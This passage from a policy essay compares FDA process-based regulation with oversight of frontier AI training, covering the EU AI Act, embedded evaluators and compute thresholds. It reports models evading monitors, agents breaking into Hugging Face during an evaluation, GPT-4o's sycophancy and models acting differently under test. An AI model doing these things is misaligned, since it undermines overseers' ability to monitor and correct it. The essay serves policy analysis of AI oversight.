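FDA relaxed its control of the process as laboratory methods for proteins improved. For AI models, by contrast, the latest evidence suggests that one important method, monitoring, is becoming harder. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this possible during the institute's pre-release testing of frontier models. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

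Developers have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control what the written reasoning contains. Base models that predict text better tend to do more reasoning unwritten. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the written part. The paper describes these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

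The comparison with proteins is imperfect because monitoring a model in use is only one part of characterizing it. Methods that examine internal activity could improve while written reasoning becomes less informative. Encouragingly, Anthropic found that paraphrasing Opus 4.6's reasoning on mathematics problems made little difference to how well a model trained on it performed, so that reasoning does not seem to carry much hidden information.

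The main difference is that scientists studying AI models are measuring something that keeps changing. An antibody made in 1995 has the same structure today, and thirty years of better instruments have made it easier to describe. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so the methods for characterizing them have to improve faster than the models change. If they don't, training would need more control under the logic FDA applies to cell therapies.

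Process-based oversight can also be useful without predicting behavior, because some training choices determine whether a later test is informative. For example, a rule that scoring code must never see a model's reasoning, with routine checks of random episodes, would help keep that reasoning useful as evidence. An inspector could verify compliance without knowing how the finished model will behave.

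### Disclosure by choice

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies involved. With biologics, doctors could report a paralyzed child, and a competitor could buy a hundred lots of Herceptin and measure them. Outsiders can also test a public AI model, and users helped expose GPT-4o's flattery. But outsiders cannot see that a dataset was missing from training or that reasoning leaked into a score, and they may lose the chance to test an old version once the company replaces it under the same name.

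Companies also decide how much to disclose. Anthropic removed some passages from its public report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 because they could help people misuse the model or would reveal commercially sensitive information. Its internal review team could read the full text, and the company planned to show it to some outside reviewers.

Most of the training errors described here were Anthropic's. It may make more errors than other developers, or it may look harder for them and publish more of what it finds. The public record isn't enough to tell which. If a regulator treated disclosed errors as a measure of carelessness, companies would have a reason to stop disclosing them.

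The cases that companies do publish are still useful. An admission of a mistake is more credible than a reassurance, because the company gains little from inventing it, and each case can add something specific to the list of steps to check. But these cases don't show how often such mistakes happen. Vezér and colleagues could count changes to antibodies because European regulators list them, and no comparable list exists for AI models. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and it admits that its release notes for the April update contained too little information about what had changed.

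## Process-based rules for software and AI that already operate

Some regulators already require companies to open their development work to inspection, or at least to keep records of it. In late 2026, two leading AI companies also let outside evaluators work in their offices. These schemes differ in what inspectors look at, in their assumptions about how the process affects the product, and in their results so far.

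### Approving the developer in place of each product

FDA tried the boldest version of process-based regulation in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which began in July 2017. Congress wrote the basic rules for medical devices in 1976 for products that rarely change, but companies update software for diagnosing or treating patients much more often. The pilot tested whether FDA could assess the developer and then review each product lightly or not at all. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a model in which FDA would appraise the company, decide whether a given product needed review, shorten the review if it did, and then follow the product's performance in use.

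FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), gives the premises behind precertification. The central premise is that a company that consistently and rigorously applies good development processes will produce safe and effective software. This applies "the process is the product" to a whole company. FDA also assumed that part of each application describes the company's general practices, and that overseeing those practices continuously could work better than reviewing them again with every product.

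FDA staff met engineers, security specialists, clinical teams and customer service staff from the nine participating organizations, in person and remotely. The FDA staff learned more from performance data, such as complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw a release, than from written procedures alone. They also distinguished organizations that could only show they had followed their own protocols from those that could name an occasion when the data had led them to improve a product. An inspector could similarly ask an AI developer to describe the last error caught by its policy on keeping a model's reasoning out of its scores, which would be more informative than the written policy.

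FDA first tested the approach on old applications. Its reviewers replaced some of the software documents with a summary of the developer's appraisal. This worked best when the summary was either a bare statement that FDA had certified the company or a full account of the appraisal. Summaries in between raised more questions than they answered. FDA then took new applications from volunteers and compared its ordinary review with a mock package built on the appraisal.

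FDA concluded that an appraisal could shorten reviews but not replace them. For moderate-risk devices as a group, it would still need to check each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. It could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which it could rely on the appraisal alone.

FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and gave mainly legal reasons for not continuing:

- Federal agencies need special approval to collect the same information from ten or more parties, so FDA had limited the pilot to nine.
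- It could use the new approach only for devices with no existing equivalent on the market, and few of the participants' products qualified.
- Each approval of such a device sets rules for all later devices like it. Terms that FDA designed for an appraised company would also have applied to competitors it had never appraised.
- FDA could not require participants to provide anything that existing law did not already require. They volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare.

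The agency said the approach would need new legislation. Steve Silverman, a former head of compliance for FDA's device center, has since argued in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves reconsideration and more support from Congress.

New legislation would remove the legal obstacles, but it would not change the finding that company appraisals leave out clinical performance. The pilot also did not test its central premise, which would have required comparing the products of well-run and badly run companies. FDA had nine volunteer companies, few devices and no criteria fixed in advance. The report acknowledges that the early appraisals were therefore less specific than regulatory decisions would need.

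### Approving a change before the company makes it

Three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave FDA the narrower power to approve predetermined change control plans. Normally, a company that significantly changes a device has to apply to FDA again. With an approved plan, it can make the listed changes without a new application each time, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The current guidance on these plans for devices that use AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates a December 2024 version.

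In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it plans to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, so that a radiologist can read the urgent images first. The company expects to retrain the software every year on images from more hospitals. Its plan might work as follows:

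1. The company describes the change. It will retrain the software on new X-rays, but the purpose, the patients and the type of image will stay the same.
2. It sets out its method. Two radiologists will label each image, and the company will keep the test images away from the training team. The new version may not detect collapsed lungs at a rate more than 3 percentage points below the old one, and the whole 95 percent margin of error has to lie above that limit. The company also sets a limit on false alarms and explains how it will tell hospitals about an update and undo one that goes wrong.
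3. It assesses the effects. Images from new hospitals might make the software worse on older scanners, so the company will test each type of scanner separately.

A year later, the company tests the retrained version on 200 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The old version found 180 of them. The new one finds 188, because it catches 12 that the old one missed and misses 4 that the old one caught. The improvement is 4 percentage points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 8, so the update passes this test. If it also passes the others, the company can release it without asking FDA again. If the company wants the software to detect pneumonia too, it has to apply to FDA.

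Like a comparability protocol for a biologic, the plan sets the tests and limits before anyone knows the results, and it works only for changes the company can foresee. But an antibody maker has to show that its product stayed the same, while a software company may improve its product as long as nothing important gets worse. The software rule is closer to what AI developers want from a new version.

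Neither scheme relies on a close link between process and product. The company describes its retraining method, but whether it can release the update depends on the test results. This works for the X-ray software because the device has one job and doctors can establish whether a lung has collapsed. A general chatbot has no comparable set of right answers, so a plan for one could cover only specific properties, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests.

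The plan also needs to control how many attempts the company makes. A version that is truly 3 points worse has a 2.5 percent chance of passing the test above. If the company trains 20 such versions and tests each on a fresh set of images, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. As with Cutter's vaccine, reporting only the successes would hide how often the company failed.

FDA's guidance is recent, and the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable. It will take years of updates to show whether devices with plans stay as safe as those FDA reviews again after each change.

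### What the European Union asks developers to write down

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their training since August 2025. Annex XI requires records of the training process, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from and how the developer filtered it, and how much computing the training used. Developers must give these records on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The law firm Sidley describes a standard form that developers can use. By comparison, the public system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives only a brief account of training.

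The developer doesn't need approval for its training recipe, and the Act sets no limits on the steps the developer records. The duty to keep records therefore rests only on the assumption that they will help someone investigate a model or interpret its test results.

Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, have further duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains which chapters apply to which developers. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the safety chapter is the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

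Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. The report describes, at a high level, the training method and data and how they differ from those of the developer's other models. It also gives the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it chooses in advance, such as whenever the run has used a certain amount of computing. The developer must also repeat its risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the case for the model's safety, such as further post-training that materially alters its abilities or tendencies.

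The developer has to define its main risk levels by what the model can do, so the decision to release is based on the product, with records of the process as a supplement.

### Models judged similarly safe to an earlier one

The chapter also contains a counterpart to comparability, which lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model and skip some of the work. The developer judges each risk separately, including the four the chapter names for every model: biological and similar weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

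A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- Either the developer released it before the Commission published the chapter, or the developer completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office.
- The developer has "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter takes this for granted if the developer built the model itself.
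- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On lightweight, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
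- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

The developer has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. In return, it does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It may also skip publishing a summary of its report and, if the model qualifies on every risk, skip the updates due every six months. It still has to assess the model itself and justify to the AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

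| Question | Comparability for a biologic (Q5E) | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Why trust the earlier product? | Clinical trials, often followed by years of use | A full risk assessment, or simply release before July 2025 |
| What has to match? | Quality attributes "highly similar" in both directions | Abilities no greater, and no known change that materially raises the risk |
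| How good must the tests be? | Able to detect a relevant difference; release tests are generally not enough | Lightweight benchmarks with a safety margin |
| What role does the process play? | The maker identifies the affected steps and tests from there onward | The conditions do not mention how the developer trained the model |

The one-sided comparison makes sense for some risks. A model with less knowledge of chemistry than its predecessor is unlikely to be more help to someone building a chemical weapon. But other risks depend on a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people, and a less capable model can have worse tendencies. For these risks, the developer mostly has to consider differences it already knows about, whereas Q5E would require more testing.

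OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o shows how this could go wrong. The update came out before the code, but the earlier GPT-4o's release date would have qualified it as a reference model. If the benchmark scores had stayed about the same, OpenAI could have argued that it knew of no relevant difference, because none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The AI Office might have replied that the testers' unease was a reasonable ground for doubt, but only if OpenAI had reported it.

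The chapter's assumption that developers understand the models they build is also optimistic. Anthropic trained several Claude models without noticing that its scoring code had access to their reasoning.

Ignoring the training process is easier to defend. Chang's team found that small models trained with the same recipe can fail on quite different jailbreaks, so a similar recipe would have been poor evidence of similar safety. But the comparison then depends entirely on tests, and the exemption also removes the independent evaluators who might have noticed that the tests were inadequate. I think it would be better to relax the publication and reporting duties and keep at least a short outside evaluation.

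Developers don't have to publish a summary for models that qualify for the exemption, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it is used. The AI Office receives the justifications, but the independent experts who led the drafting thought it lacked the staff for its job and recommended that its AI safety unit grow to 100 people.

The part of the AI Act that most resembles good manufacturing practice covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Article 17 requires their developers to run a quality-management system, with written procedures for design, data handling, testing, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI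 built into products covered by other EU safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The quality-management requirement therefore has no track record yet.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company. He wrote that they would help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The arrangement was modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

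Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, points out that evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before release. By then a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and controls as on the model, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well during it. Apollo adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

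On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their reports.

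OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study, by a team of six, of whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. The study covers the training process in one of its four questions, which is whether training gives models an incentive to do so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the quality of the product tests that OpenAI runs after post-training.

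Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

Embedded evaluators can examine both the training process and the resulting model, so they don't have to assume that a good process yields a good model. They can find out whether a strange reward in training led to strange behavior later. This might eventually produce the evidence on process and outcome that the precertification pilot failed to collect, but only if evaluators see many models over several years.

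In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reports that two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents for misbehavior. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

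Monitoring is a good example of process control that doesn't depend on predicting the finished model, because it can reveal problems while the developer can still act. Outside researchers established that this control was missing, which no test of a released model would have shown.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger from models that automate AI research. It published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in line with the updated review.

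The main weakness so far is the limit on what evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out. FDA inspectors also keep trade secrets, but FDA can withhold a license because of what they saw. METR can only publish, so redactions limit it more.

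Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The last objection seems the strongest to me, because Anthropic invited METR, whereas makers of biologics have had to let federal inspectors in since 1902 to keep their licenses.

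### The proposal to make inspection compulsory

A law could prevent companies from ending the inspections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that Congress require frontier developers to accept evaluators inside their companies, assess risks and submit to outside testing. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

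Anthropic could benefit from such a law, since a large company can pay for inspections more easily than a new rival can. The originator companies that wanted FDA to keep requiring efficacy trials for biosimilars also had a commercial motive, but that did not make their argument wrong. Anthropic already voluntarily bears some of the cost of inspection, and the proposal would restrict its own training.

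How serious the problem is will depend on the details of the law. If developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators would have a reason to please them. If the rules applied to companies far behind the frontier, they would mostly protect the leaders. Sacks's objection is stronger against a law with either feature than against compulsory inspection itself.

### Training compute as the trigger

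Any such law has to specify which developers it covers, and legislators have usually chosen a measure of the process. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26. Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much computing it will need, so a regulator can identify a large run before there is a model to test. Both thresholds rely on a loose link between process and product, since they assume that more computing tends to produce a more capable model and that more capable models are more dangerous.

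Thresholds can catch too many models. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement on the final text, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years, most of them not at the frontier. They suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and also considering measures of capability.

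Computing thresholds can also miss frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that relied only on a 10^26 threshold would not have covered those models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods, though he describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He adds that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have usually been too high, so a regulator needs the developer's own figures.

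*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, in about 15 months a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one that needs 10^26 today. A fixed computing threshold would miss models as capable as those it was written for, while covering more and more ordinary ones.

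Raising the computing threshold would catch fewer ordinary models but miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. A regulator could avoid some of this trade-off by using computing only to decide who has to give notice of a training run. Early tests during the run, like those in the EU's safety chapter, could then show which models need closer inspection. This would still miss a developer that reached the frontier with very little computing, so the law would also need a trigger based on what the finished model can do.
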